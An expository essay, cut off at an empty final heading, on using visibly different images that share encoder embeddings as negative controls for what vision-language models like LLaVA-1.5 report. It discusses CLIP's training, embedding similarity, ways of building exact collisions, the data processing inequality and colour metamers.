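# Visually different images with the same embedding as negative controls for what AI models say they see

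## How an image reaches a model's answer, and what a negative control is

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Its vision encoder, a neural network, turns each image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model writes the answer from those vectors and the user's question, without access to the pixels. Some pairs of images look plainly different to people, but the encoder gives them the same vectors, or nearly the same. If those vectors are all the language model receives, the difference between the two images cannot have affected its answer. Such a pair can serve as a negative control, a test condition in which the cause under study cannot act while other influences still can. An encoder produces more than one kind of vector, and how good the control is depends on which kind the two images share.

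### From photograph to answer

Suppose a model called LLaVA-1.5 is given a photograph of a mug to the left of a plate, an example from *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which joined two existing networks, the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and the open language model Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5, an improved version, followed within months in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It is old by the standards of the field, but its layout is still common. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes modern vision-language models in general as an encoder, a language model and a mechanism connecting them.

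The software first pads the photograph to a square, as *OnceSelect* (2026) describes for training LLaVA, and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. It then cuts the square into 576 patches, 24 along each side, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. The mug might cover forty patches and the plate eighty, but no single patch shows that one object is to the left of the other.

The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a position code, a second vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Without the position code, the encoder would treat the patches as an unordered set. The encoder also includes one vector, the [CLS] token, that doesn't correspond to any of the 576 patches. All 577 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every vector is updated with a weighted mixture of the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch that shows part of the mug contains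 information about the mug's surroundings as well as its glaze.

CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 use different parts of the encoder's output. CLIP uses only the [CLS] token, which a final projection shortens to 768 numbers. The result is the pooled embedding, the single vector that represents the whole image when CLIP compares a picture with a caption. LLaVA-1.5 instead gives its language model the 576 patch tokens, one vector per patch, taken from the encoder's next-to-last layer, before the pooled embedding is computed. The patch tokens contain 589,824 numbers in total, compared with 768 in the pooled embedding. These counts don't show how much information either holds about the mug, but they are a reason to be careful with the phrase "the same embedding", which can refer to one vector or to hundreds.

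A connector, in LLaVA-1.5 a small two-layer network, converts each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of the vectors that Vicuna uses for words. The converted tokens and the vectors for the words of the question then form one sequence, as *Imp* (2024) describes, and the language model continues it token by token. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens x₁ to x_L is a product:

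p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

In this formula, "image" means only the patch tokens. When "left" gets a higher probability than "right" at the step that decides the answer, the output reads "the mug is on the left". A report is a statement like this one, in which a model says what an image shows. The encoder's weights stayed frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 can use exactly the same encoder and differ only in which of its outputs they use.

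At some point along this route, the mug's position is turned into the word "left". In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) name three places the direction could come from: the content of the patches, the position code in the encoder, and the order and position numbers of the visual tokens in the language model. They tested newer open models by mirroring only the encoder's horizontal position code, with the pixels unchanged. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, the answer then matched the one for a truly flipped photograph on 84.3 to 93.2% of left–right questions. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped image. The first result somewhat overstates the effect, because with two possible answers, any disturbance that changes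 the answer counts as a success. Shifting the code sideways by half the grid also flipped most answers. Still, the direction seems to enter these models mainly through the encoder, so two images would have to coincide there for the difference to disappear.

### What CLIP's training rewards

The way OpenAI trained CLIP is the likeliest reason its image encoder would give a mug on the left and a mug on the right nearly the same pooled embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million captioned images to predict which caption belongs to which image.

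The measure of fit between an image and a caption is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles, and their lengths play no part. In each training step CLIP embeds a batch of N images and their N captions and computes the similarity s(i, j) of every image i with every caption j. The loss for image i is

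−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a learned scaling constant. A matching term does the same for captions. The loss falls when an image sits closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1 in the batch.

Suppose the caption is "blue mug and plate on a breakfast table". To pick it out from thousands of captions about dogs, cars and weddings, the pooled embedding must encode a mug, a plate, blue and perhaps breakfast. Encoding which side the mug is on would help only if the batch also held a caption that matched the photograph in everything except that detail, which will almost never happen. So nothing in the training forces the encoder to include it in the one vector used to match captions.

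Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, looked for this gap in LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web images. Common spatial terms such as "under" or "left of" appeared in about 0.2% of captions. People who caption pictures leave out what seems obvious, such as a house being above the water, and what depends on viewpoint, such as left and right. They also summarise, writing "a cluttered kitchen" rather than saying that a fork is to the left of a knife. LAION-2B is only a stand-in for the training data of OpenAI's CLIP, because it was used to train OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation.

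The same researchers also compared position with colour, which captions presumably mention far more often. They photographed household objects from a tripod, moving one object between shots and changing little else, and called the set of 820 images What'sUp. On a sample of these images, four CLIP-type models chose the correct caption from four spatial options 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. When the researchers recoloured the objects and offered four captions with different colours, the models were right every time.

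Rare captions are probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data and added deliberately wrong captions with "left" and "right" exchanged, so that the loss depended on telling the two apart. CLIP still did as poorly on left and right as before. They froze the image encoder in those runs, which limits what could change, but unfreezing the encoder of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, did not help either. Caption statistics explain why training never required the detail, but better captions would not necessarily restore it.

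### Scoring one image and scoring two

Li and colleagues tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on What'sUp, using two photographs that differ in the relation between the objects and the two matching captions. For each photograph, they counted the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the pooled image embedding as CLIP's answer. For LLaVA, they asked whether the photograph shows what each caption describes and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

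Individual accuracy is the share of images the model answers correctly, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which both answers are correct. Coin-flipping gives 50% individual accuracy and 25% pair accuracy. Always answering "left" also gives 50% individual accuracy, but 0% pair accuracy.

On one set of left–right pairs, CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of individual images (individual accuracy) but for both images in only 1.9% of pairs (pair accuracy). It therefore got exactly one image right in about 94% of pairs. Since the two photographs in a pair call for opposite captions, CLIP must have chosen the same caption for both in those cases. Individual accuracy alone would have looked like random guessing, but the pair results show that CLIP's choice hardly depended on which photograph it was given. LLaVA-1.5, which uses patch tokens from the same frozen encoder, had an individual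 accuracy of 96.6% and a pair accuracy of 93.2%.

### Negative and positive controls

A single correct report that the mug is on the left doesn't show that the mug's position caused the model's answer. Cui and colleagues noticed that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, partly falls back on "left" when they disturb its position code, and Kamath and colleagues found models that gave the same one or two prepositions for every image. Either habit produces true statements about a fair number of photographs. Cui and colleagues also cite a comparison in which 14 models answered spatial questions about a blank image as a check. In every capable model, answers about left and right depended on the picture, but answers about above and below came largely from prior expectation, so a model can get those right with little information from the photograph.

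Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when an association could have a cause other than the one they care about. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. During influenza season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people, which looks like the effect of a very good vaccine. But before the season, when there was hardly any influenza for a vaccine to prevent, the ratio was 0.39, an even larger apparent benefit. Healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not remove the resulting bias. That bias was large enough to account for the entire association during the season, though this doesn't rule out that the vaccine also did some good.

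*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised among epidemiologists the laboratory term for this kind of check. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates that paper's two conditions for a valid negative control. The cause under study has no effect in the control, and the suspected sources of bias act there as they do in the main comparison. Deaths before the season nearly meet both conditions, because the vaccine has almost nothing to prevent, while frail people still die more often and still get vaccinated less. Researchers tend to neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why the biases should be the same.

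A positive control, by contrast, is a test condition in which the cause is known to act, and it shows whether the test can detect that cause. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a laboratory screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. Some wells on a plate receive a candidate compound. The negative control wells receive nothing and should show no inhibition, and the positive control wells receive an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely. If biofilm grows in the positive control wells, the assay is faulty, and a candidate's failure on that plate is very weak evidence that the compound doesn't work.

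A blank image is an easy but rough negative control for a vision-language model. It meets the first condition because it has no mug whose position could matter. But it meets the second poorly, because it also removes the plate, the table and the lighting, and a model may respond to an empty picture in ways it never responds to a photograph.

Two photographs with the same code would make a better negative control. Suppose they show the same mug and plate on the same table, with the mug on the left in one and on the right in the other, and both reach the language model as the same 576 vectors. The difference in position cannot influence the answer, but the wording of the question, the presence of a mug and a plate, and any bias towards "left" still can. If the model reports that the mug is on the left, something other than the mug's actual position caused that answer. A similar pair whose vectors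 differ, and which the model is known to tell apart, can serve as the positive control. "Natural" pairs are found among ordinary images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected its CLIP-blind pairs, visibly different images with very similar pooled embeddings, from the public collections ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics. A pair can also be made by optimisation, which changes the pixels of one image little by little until its vectors match those of another. This can leave faint artificial patterns in the image, and a sceptic could then attribute the model's answer to those patterns, an objection that does not apply to two ordinary photographs.

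## Near-identical and exactly identical embeddings

Suppose someone claims that two visibly different photographs x and y have "the same embedding". Write p(x) for the pooled embedding of x, and z(x) for everything a given language model receives from the encoder, which in LLaVA-1.5 means the 576 patch tokens. The claim could then mean any of the following:

- **High similarity:** cos(p(x), p(y)) is above some threshold, such as 0.95.
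- **Equal pooled embeddings:** p(x) = p(y) in all 768 numbers.
- **Equal input to the language model:** z(x) = z(y).

Equal pooled embeddings always have a cosine similarity of 1, but so do embeddings that point in the same direction and differ in length. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, so length doesn't affect the comparison. Length can matter in some image generators, which use the embedding before this scaling, as Levi and Gilboa (2024) point out in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*.

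Identical pooled embeddings don't guarantee identical patch tokens, or vice versa, because the pooled embedding comes from the [CLS] token alone. But if the pixels that enter the encoder are identical for two images, all of the encoder's outputs are identical too.

### How close is 0.95?

For two vectors u and v of length 1, the distance between them follows directly from the cosine:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

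‖u − v‖ = √(2(1 − cos(u, v)))

At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the threshold that *Eyes Wide Shut?* used for its CLIP-blind pairs, the Euclidean distance between two unit-length embeddings is √0.1, or about 0.32. At 0.995 it is 0.10. Vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, and opposite vectors are 2 apart. Raising the cosine from 0.95 to 0.995 removes nine tenths of its gap from 1 but only about two thirds of the distance, because the distance is proportional to the square root of that gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives 2(1 − cos) as the Euclidean distance, but that is the squared distance. For a pair at 0.95 it gives 0.1, about a third of the actual distance.

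Even CLIP's own output can differ meaningfully between two images whose embeddings are 0.32 apart. Replacing one image with the other can change the similarity to a caption by up to 0.32, although few real captions will come near that limit. CLIP then divides similarities by its scaling constant τ, which Liang and colleagues put at 1/100 after training, so an increase of just 0.01 in a caption's similarity multiplies its odds against the other captions by about 2.7.

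Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, use a toy example to show what cosine similarity can miss. Take the vectors [10, 11, 12] and [12, 11, 10]. Their cosine similarity is

(10·12 + 11·11 + 12·10) / (10² + 11² + 12²) = 361/365 ≈ 0.989

The two vectors are nearly identical by the usual threshold, but the numbers rise in one and fall in the other, so their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. A network can easily separate them by subtracting the first number from the third, which gives 2 for the rising vector and −2 for the falling one.

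The two vectors have a high cosine similarity because they share a large component. Each is the sum of [11, 11, 11] and a small deviation, which is [−1, 0, 1] for one and [1, 0, −1] for the other. Without the shared component, their cosine similarity is −1. The meaning of a high cosine similarity between two real CLIP embeddings therefore depends on how much CLIP embeddings have in common in general.

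### Crowded embeddings

CLIP's embeddings of different photographs have a lot in common. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned images, and used one of CLIP's image encoders to compare every pair. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. Random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of that encoder's pooled embedding, would have an average cosine similarity of 0 and seldom exceed 0.15.

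This crowding occurs even without training on captions. In a randomly initialised ResNet, an older type of image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 would count nearly every pair of images in that network as identically embedded, whatever they showed. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated images score in the same encoder.

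Levi and Gilboa describe the shape of the crowd for CLIP. Image embeddings lie in a thin, roughly ellipsoidal shell whose centre is well away from the origin. On MS-COCO, the length of the mean vector m is 0.94 times the overall spread s of the embeddings around it. From this ratio one can estimate the cosine similarity of two unrelated images:

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²) = 0.94² / (0.94² + 1) ≈ 0.47

This agrees with the average that Liang and colleagues measured. The same reasoning gives a rough correction for crowding. If two typical images have cosine similarity c, then after subtracting the mean vector from both, their similarity is about

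(c − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47)

Removing the shared part lowers a raw similarity of 0.95 to 0.91, and one of 0.995 to 0.99. So the two embeddings in a typical CLIP-blind pair are close even for a crowded space, unlike the toy vectors, whose similarity collapsed under the same step. This estimate is limited because it comes from a smaller CLIP encoder than the one used for the published CLIP-blind pairs, and it assumes both images are typical.

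Levi and Gilboa define an image's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all the others, and they can predict it almost perfectly from the image's similarity to the mean vector (correlation 0.9998). High-conformity images show scenes that could be almost anywhere, while low-conformity images show distinctive people or objects. They argue that the caption of a common scene often fits other images in the training batch as well. CLIP's loss treats those other images as wrong answers, and an embedding near the mean, where contrasts are weaker, reduces the resulting penalty. Most of the evidence that conformity tracks how common a scene is comes from examples, but if it is right, two ordinary kitchens have a higher baseline similarity than two unusual photographs. A score of 0.95 between the kitchens is then less surprising, and weaker evidence of a special blind spot.

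### The dispute over calibration

A more basic worry about comparing images with each other in CLIP is that its loss only compares images with captions. According to *Cross the Gap* (2025), this leaves CLIP with "intra-modal misalignment", meaning that similarities between two images or between two texts are unreliable even where similarities between image and text are good. Two papers from 2026 disagree about this claim.

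*IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) supports the hypothesis by calculating how CLIP's loss changes an image's vector during training. One term pulls the vector towards that of the image's caption. The only term that compares images with images pairs each image with itself and just keeps the vector's length normalised, so no term directly pulls similar images together.

Magistri and colleagues then examined the two matrices that project images and captions into the shared space. The product of these matrices stretches some directions much more than others. When they kept only the 50 most stretched directions, cosine similarities were very high for both matching and non-matching images. The directions in the middle of the range separated the two groups much better, and dropping the most and least stretched directions improved image retrieval. Part of a score like 0.95 could therefore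 come from directions that reveal little about whether two images show the same thing.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, doubt that there is a fault to correct. Earlier work had argued that fixing an image's similarity to one caption leaves the image free to lie anywhere on a circle around that caption, so that two images with the same score could be close together or far apart. Herzog and Wang reply that each image is tied to many captions at once. Let the rows of a matrix T be the embeddings of d captions, where d is the number of dimensions, and let s be the list of an image's similarities to them. Then

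s = T p(x), and so p(x) = T⁻¹ s

as long as the caption embeddings are linearly independent. The similarities to captions fix the image's embedding, and with it the image's similarity to every other image.

Herzog and Wang also checked whether the supposed symptoms of misalignment are specific to CLIP. One symptom was CLIP's poor image-to-image retrieval on a simple set of dog and cat photographs, where it scored 87.1. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored even lower, at 81.8 and 84.3. Both were trained with an image-to-image loss, so the lack of one can't explain their low scores. Herzog and Wang attribute the low scores to the task, since a photograph of a dog and one of a cat may be alike in every other respect. When they kept only the directions along which the names of object classes vary, average retrieval with a large CLIP model rose from 53.7 to 61.3. The same step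 made retrieval worse when the task was to match driving scenes by weather. They acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment.

Their algebra answers the claim that CLIP's image distances are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that those distances track what people see. For the mug and plate, it suggests they don't. If every caption fits the two photographs equally well, p(x) = T⁻¹s gives them the same embedding, even if a person can easily tell them apart. Both papers also found that discarding some directions made similarity scores more useful for a given task. A score of 0.95 therefore depends on how much weight CLIP gives each kind of difference, and CLIP gives very little to left-right differences. Li and colleagues report that pairs of photographs that differ in this way have an average similarity of 0.995 in one part of What'sUp.

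### Why some pooled embeddings must be equal

Two different images can have exactly the same pooled embedding. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers, and the pooled embedding contains 768. The encoder is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the pixels cause only small changes in the output. Invariance of domain, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, implies that no continuous function maps a region of a higher-dimensional space one-to-one into a lower-dimensional one.

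Collisions, where two inputs have the same output, are unavoidable in the simplest case, a continuous function that assigns one number to each point of a plane. If two points A and B on a circle have the same value, they collide. If their values differ, the function takes every value in between along each of the two arcs from A to B, so each of those values occurs at least twice.

Patch tokens, however, can have more dimensions than the image. LLaVA-1.5 turns a 336-pixel image, which contains 338,688 values, into patch tokens containing 589,824 numbers, so the dimensions don't guarantee that any two different images share the same tokens. Two images could still share them, because a function can map different inputs to the same output regardless of the output's dimension.

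Brouwer's theorem covers images whose pixels can take any value in a range. Pixels in a stored photograph are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two different stored photographs will share an embedding. The function a + b√2, for example, assigns the same number to many different points (a, b) in the plane, but never to two different points with whole-number coordinates. An encoder could in principle behave the same way, giving identical embeddings to many pairs of images but never to two different images that a file can store.

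Research on language models suggests that different inputs normally get different vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) starts from the fact that a language model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts. For any two of them, the difference between their internal vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights (a particularly well-behaved kind of smooth function). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Because there are finitely many pairs, almost every choice of weights gives all prompts different vectors, and training for a finite time doesn't change this. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) relies on the same mathematics, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a version for transformers with random initial weights. These results are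 about text, but the argument probably also applies to CLIP's image encoder, since it has similar components and the set of storable images is finite.

This assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. If each of the 768 numbers takes 16 bits, a pooled embedding has 12,288 bits, while a 224×224-pixel image has 1,204,224. There are therefore far more possible images than possible embeddings, so many images must share an embedding. The patch tokens of LLaVA-1.5 have about 9.4 million bits and the image has 2.7 million, so again the count doesn't guarantee that any two images share the same tokens.

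Almost all of the images in this count look like television static. There are 2 to the power of 12,288 possible embeddings, far more than the number of photographs ever taken, so every real photograph could have its own. Some different images do share a pooled embedding, but this count is no reason to think that an ordinary picture of a mug and one of a plate do.

Optimisation can get very close to a collision from an ordinary starting point. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, take an image x and an unrelated target image t, then adjust the pixels of x step by step to reduce

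½ ‖p(x + Δ) − p(t)‖²

where Δ is the change made so far. The altered image still looks like x to a person, but its embedding almost matches that of t. ImageBind, a model built on CLIP, then puts both images in the same class. Salman and colleagues explain why this is so easy. Close to any given image the encoder is roughly linear, and with 150,528 inputs and 768 outputs, there are at least 149,760 independent directions in which the pixels can change while the embedding stays the same to a first approximation. The resulting pairs are near-identical rather than identical, and although both images look natural, one contains a pattern that no camera would produce.

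### Images that coincide exactly

In the most natural-looking pairs with exactly identical embeddings, preprocessing removes the difference before the image reaches the encoder. OpenAI's released code for CLIP scales a photograph so that its shorter side matches the encoder's input size, then crops it to the central square. With a 224-pixel input, a photograph of 1,200 by 800 pixels shrinks to 336 by 224, and the crop removes 56 columns from each side, a third of the picture in total. If someone edits a person into the far left of the photograph and changes nothing else, the encoder receives exactly the same pixels as before. The edit has to stay slightly clear of the crop line, because each pixel of the smaller image blends several neighbouring pixels of the original.

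Both pictures can look ordinary, but they have to come from one file, since two separate exposures would differ at least in sensor noise. The method only works for systems that crop images. LLaVA's padding lets the margins reach the encoder. Systems that use the same encoder can differ in this way, so one has to check the preprocessing code of the particular system.

Scaling can hide a difference in the middle of the picture too. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, exploit the fact that common image software does its scaling with whole-number weights. When the bicubic filter in Pillow, a widely used Python library, halves the width of an image, it computes each new column from eight old ones, weighted in the proportions

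−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3

Adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighbouring columns, starting at the right offset, leaves every column of the smaller image exactly unchanged. For the smaller image's column whose four middle weights fall on these columns, the changes add up to 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. For the column next to it, they add up to −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it visible, and it still cancels provided no pixel goes below 0 or above 255.

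Cakiroglu and colleagues used patterns of this kind to make pairs of images, one with two marks and one with three, that become the same model input after scaling. In all 15 pairs they built for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and all 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scaled images were identical to the last bit, so the patch tokens are identical as well. These pairs are less natural than cropped ones. The method worked for 17 of the 20 bicubic configurations they examined, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor, and photographs rarely have a suitable size. Of 200 benchmark images that they first resized to fit, 48 gave an exact pair, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of those.

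Differences between images can also disappear in the encoder's first layer. This layer multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a fixed matrix. The matrix's null space is the set of changes that it maps to zero, so adding one of them to a patch doesn't affect the layer's output or anything computed from it. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If the layer reduces them to 768 numbers, the null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the original 3,072. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) computes the actual dimensions for several pretrained vision transformers, the family of patch-based networks that includes CLIP's encoder.

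| Model and patch width | Values per patch | Embedding length | Null-space dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-large, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-tiny, 16 pixels | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small, 16 pixels | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base, 16 pixels | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large, 16 pixels | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |
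| ViT-base, 8 pixels | 192 | 768 | 0 |

These are general-purpose models, but the same arithmetic applies to any CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches and 768 numbers per patch. It doesn't guarantee a null space for the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, whose 14-pixel patches have only 588 values and become 1,024 numbers. The arithmetic gives only the minimum size of the null space. For the 16-pixel ViT-base that minimum is zero, but the null space has 2 dimensions.

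A null-space image looks like a photograph under a layer of coloured noise. In Liu and colleagues' example, the noise is easy to see but doesn't change the model's prediction. The noise values are fractional, though, and an image file needs whole numbers. Rounding adds an error of up to half a unit to each value, and that error generally lies outside the null space. Cakiroglu and colleagues similarly rounded fractional patterns that should have cancelled in the scaling step. None of the 72 rounded patterns gave identical outputs, and about 1% of output values still differed. Scaled images are also rounded to whole numbers, which hides small errors. An encoder's first layer works with much finer numbers, so rounded null-space noise will very probably change its output slightly. The pair's embeddings are then nearly identical rather than exactly identical.

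Exact collisions between unedited photographs occur, at least for a much shorter code. Apple's NeuralHash, a neural network developed to recognise copies of known illegal images, reduces each picture to 96 bits. Brad Dwyer, writing for the computer-vision company Roboflow (2021), computed the codes of 1,431,168 ImageNet images and found 595 matches apart from duplicate files. Nearly all were resized, cropped or watermarked versions of the same picture, which NeuralHash is supposed to match. Two of the matches were between different pictures, one of a nail with a ski and the other of a hatchet with a nematode worm.

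Dwyer puts the rate at two matches in two trillion pairs, but this counts every pair twice, so there are only about one trillion distinct pairs. If NeuralHash codes were spread evenly over all 2⁹⁶ possibilities, we would expect about 10⁻¹⁷ chance matches. Finding two suggests that these codes cluster too, and all four photographs do have plain backgrounds. At 16 bits per number, CLIP's pooled embedding is 128 times as long as a NeuralHash code, and there seems to be no report of two unedited, visibly different photographs with exactly the same pooled embedding.

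## The argument from identical embeddings to missing visual information

Suppose the two mug-and-plate photographs really did coincide in everything a model receives. Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs like this, though with hidden marks instead of mugs. Call the photograph with the mug on the left x and the one with the mug on the right y. The claim that the mug's position can't affect what the model reports rests on three premises:

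1. The two images are identical at some stage of the system: z(x) = z(y).
2. Everything the system receives from the image passes through that stage.
3. The text and all other inputs are the same for both images.

It follows that every possible report has the same probability for x as for y. Write q for the other inputs and r for any report. Because the image can influence r only through z,

p(r | x, q) = p(r | z(x), q) = p(r | z(y), q) = p(r | y, q)

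Besides "left" and "right", "every possible report" includes the model's explanation of its answer, its stated confidence and a refusal to answer. The model produces these from the same inputs for both images, so each is equally likely whichever image it is shown.

A bottleneck is a stage that everything from the image must pass through, and most systems have several in a row. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) uses U for the encoder's patch features and V for the visual tokens that the connector makes from them. The connector is a fixed function, so images with the same U always have the same V, but images with different U could also have the same V. Comparing images at V therefore identifies every matching pair that comparing them at U would, and possibly more.

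Connectors may well discard some of the information the encoder provides. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) reports that 40 to 60% of the nearest-neighbour rankings among images changed after the images passed through the connector. That alone doesn't prove that information was lost, since a reversible function can also change which images are neighbours. In the same study, errors in reconstructing particular patches' features from the connector's output helped explain wrong answers about fine detail. This is better evidence of loss, although a weak reconstruction method could also cause such errors.

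### The data processing inequality

The result is a special case of a theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality. It concerns three random variables A → B → C, where C depends on A only through B. Xie, in *Data-processing, Fano*, defines such a chain by the way its joint probability factors:

p(a, b, c) = p(a) p(b | a) p(c | b)

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the two are independent. The inequality is

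I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

In words, no processing of B can add information about A. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* calls the middle variable the bottleneck. The proof, which the lecture notes *Properties of Information Measures 2* begin from the chain rule, splits the information that B and C jointly carry about A in two ways:

I(A; B, C) = I(A; C) + I(A; B | C) = I(A; B) + I(A; C | B)

The last term is 0 because C contains no further information about A once we know B. The term I(A; B | C) can't be negative, so I(A; C) can't exceed I(A; B).

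To apply this to the photographs, let a fair coin toss D decide whether the model receives x or y. Let Z be the vectors at the bottleneck and R the report, with the question held fixed, so that D → Z → R. Since z(x) = z(y), Z is the same whichever way the coin lands, so I(D; Z) = 0 and therefore I(D; R) = 0. Someone who reads the report and guesses which photograph the model received will be right half the time on average, however detailed the report is.

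The calculation applies only to this pair. Across all photographs, the same vectors can carry a lot of information about what an image shows, including where the mugs are.

The inequality also places no limit on the two answers when the embeddings are nearly identical, such as a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Mutual information depends on whether the two codes differ, not on how far apart they are. If z(x) and z(y) differ only in the last decimal place of a single number, Z still determines the coin toss completely, and I(D; Z) is a full bit.

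### Metamers and linking propositions

Vision scientists made the same argument about the human eye long before there were image encoders. Most people have three types of cone, the receptors for colour vision. A cone's response depends on how much light it absorbs in total, and the wavelengths that made up the total leave no separate trace. For a light with energy E(λ) at wavelength λ, the response of cone type k is roughly

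cₖ = ∫ Sₖ(λ) E(λ) dλ, for k = 1, 2, 3

where Sₖ(λ) is the cone's sensitivity. A light can mix wavelengths in endless ways, but the cones reduce it to three numbers, so many different lights have the same effect on them. Such lights are called metamers. Pure yellow light, for example, can look exactly like a suitable mixture of red and green.

In 1960 the physiologist G. S. Brindley stated the general principle. If two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, a person's reports of the resulting sensations must be indistinguishable too. Davida Teller examined this principle in "Linking Propositions", a 1984 paper that Noë and Thompson (2002) reprint in *Vision and Mind*. A linking proposition connects a claim about the nervous system with a claim about perception. Brindley's principle has four related forms, which carry over to a vision-language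 model as follows:

| Form | For a person | For a model | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Same signals, so same sensations | Same inputs, so same report probabilities | Yes |
| Contrapositive | Different sensations, so different signals | Different report probabilities, so different inputs | Yes |
| Converse | Same sensations, so same signals | Same report probabilities, so same inputs | Not in general |
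| Contrapositive of the converse | Different signals, so different sensations | Different inputs, so different report probabilities | Not in general |

The contrapositive of Brindley's principle is more useful in experiments than the principle itself. If a model reliably gives different reports about x and y while the text and everything else stay the same, then it received different vectors for the two images, however high their cosine similarity.

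The converse fails because a difference can be lost later in the system. Teller cites the first minutes of adapting to the dark, when two lights can affect the receptors differently and still look the same because a later stage of the visual system loses the difference. Similarly, a model that gives the same answer about two photographs may have received different embeddings and not used the difference, so equal answers are poor evidence of equal embeddings.

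Brindley's principle covers only identical signals, so it doesn't apply to a CLIP-blind pair, whose signals are only similar. In 1896 the psychologist G. E. Müller proposed as an axiom that similar sensations go with similar bodily processes, and the reverse. Brindley kept only the claim about identity because he thought the others lacked rigour. Teller agrees that similar signals need not produce similar sensations, but she thinks vision science may need to assume that similar sensations have similar neural codes.

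The vision scientist H. B. Barlow pointed out that even the claim about identical signals might never apply to people, because nerve signals are noisy and one stimulus never produces quite the same signal twice. Teller's remedy is to compare the statistics of signals and sensations over many trials. Digital models need this remedy less, because two arrays of numbers can match exactly. But Barlow's objection still applies to unedited photographs, since there seem to be no known cases of visibly different ones with identical embeddings.

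Teller also used the term "bridge locus" for the set of neurons whose activity directly underlies what a person perceives. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, doubts that the idea is precise enough to reason with, because the brain's visual representations probably form a tangled web. This criticism doesn't affect Brindley's principle, which requires only a stage that all the signals must pass through, and the optic nerves are a good candidate. In an open model, researchers can read the code to see where such a stage is.

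### Hatfield's objection

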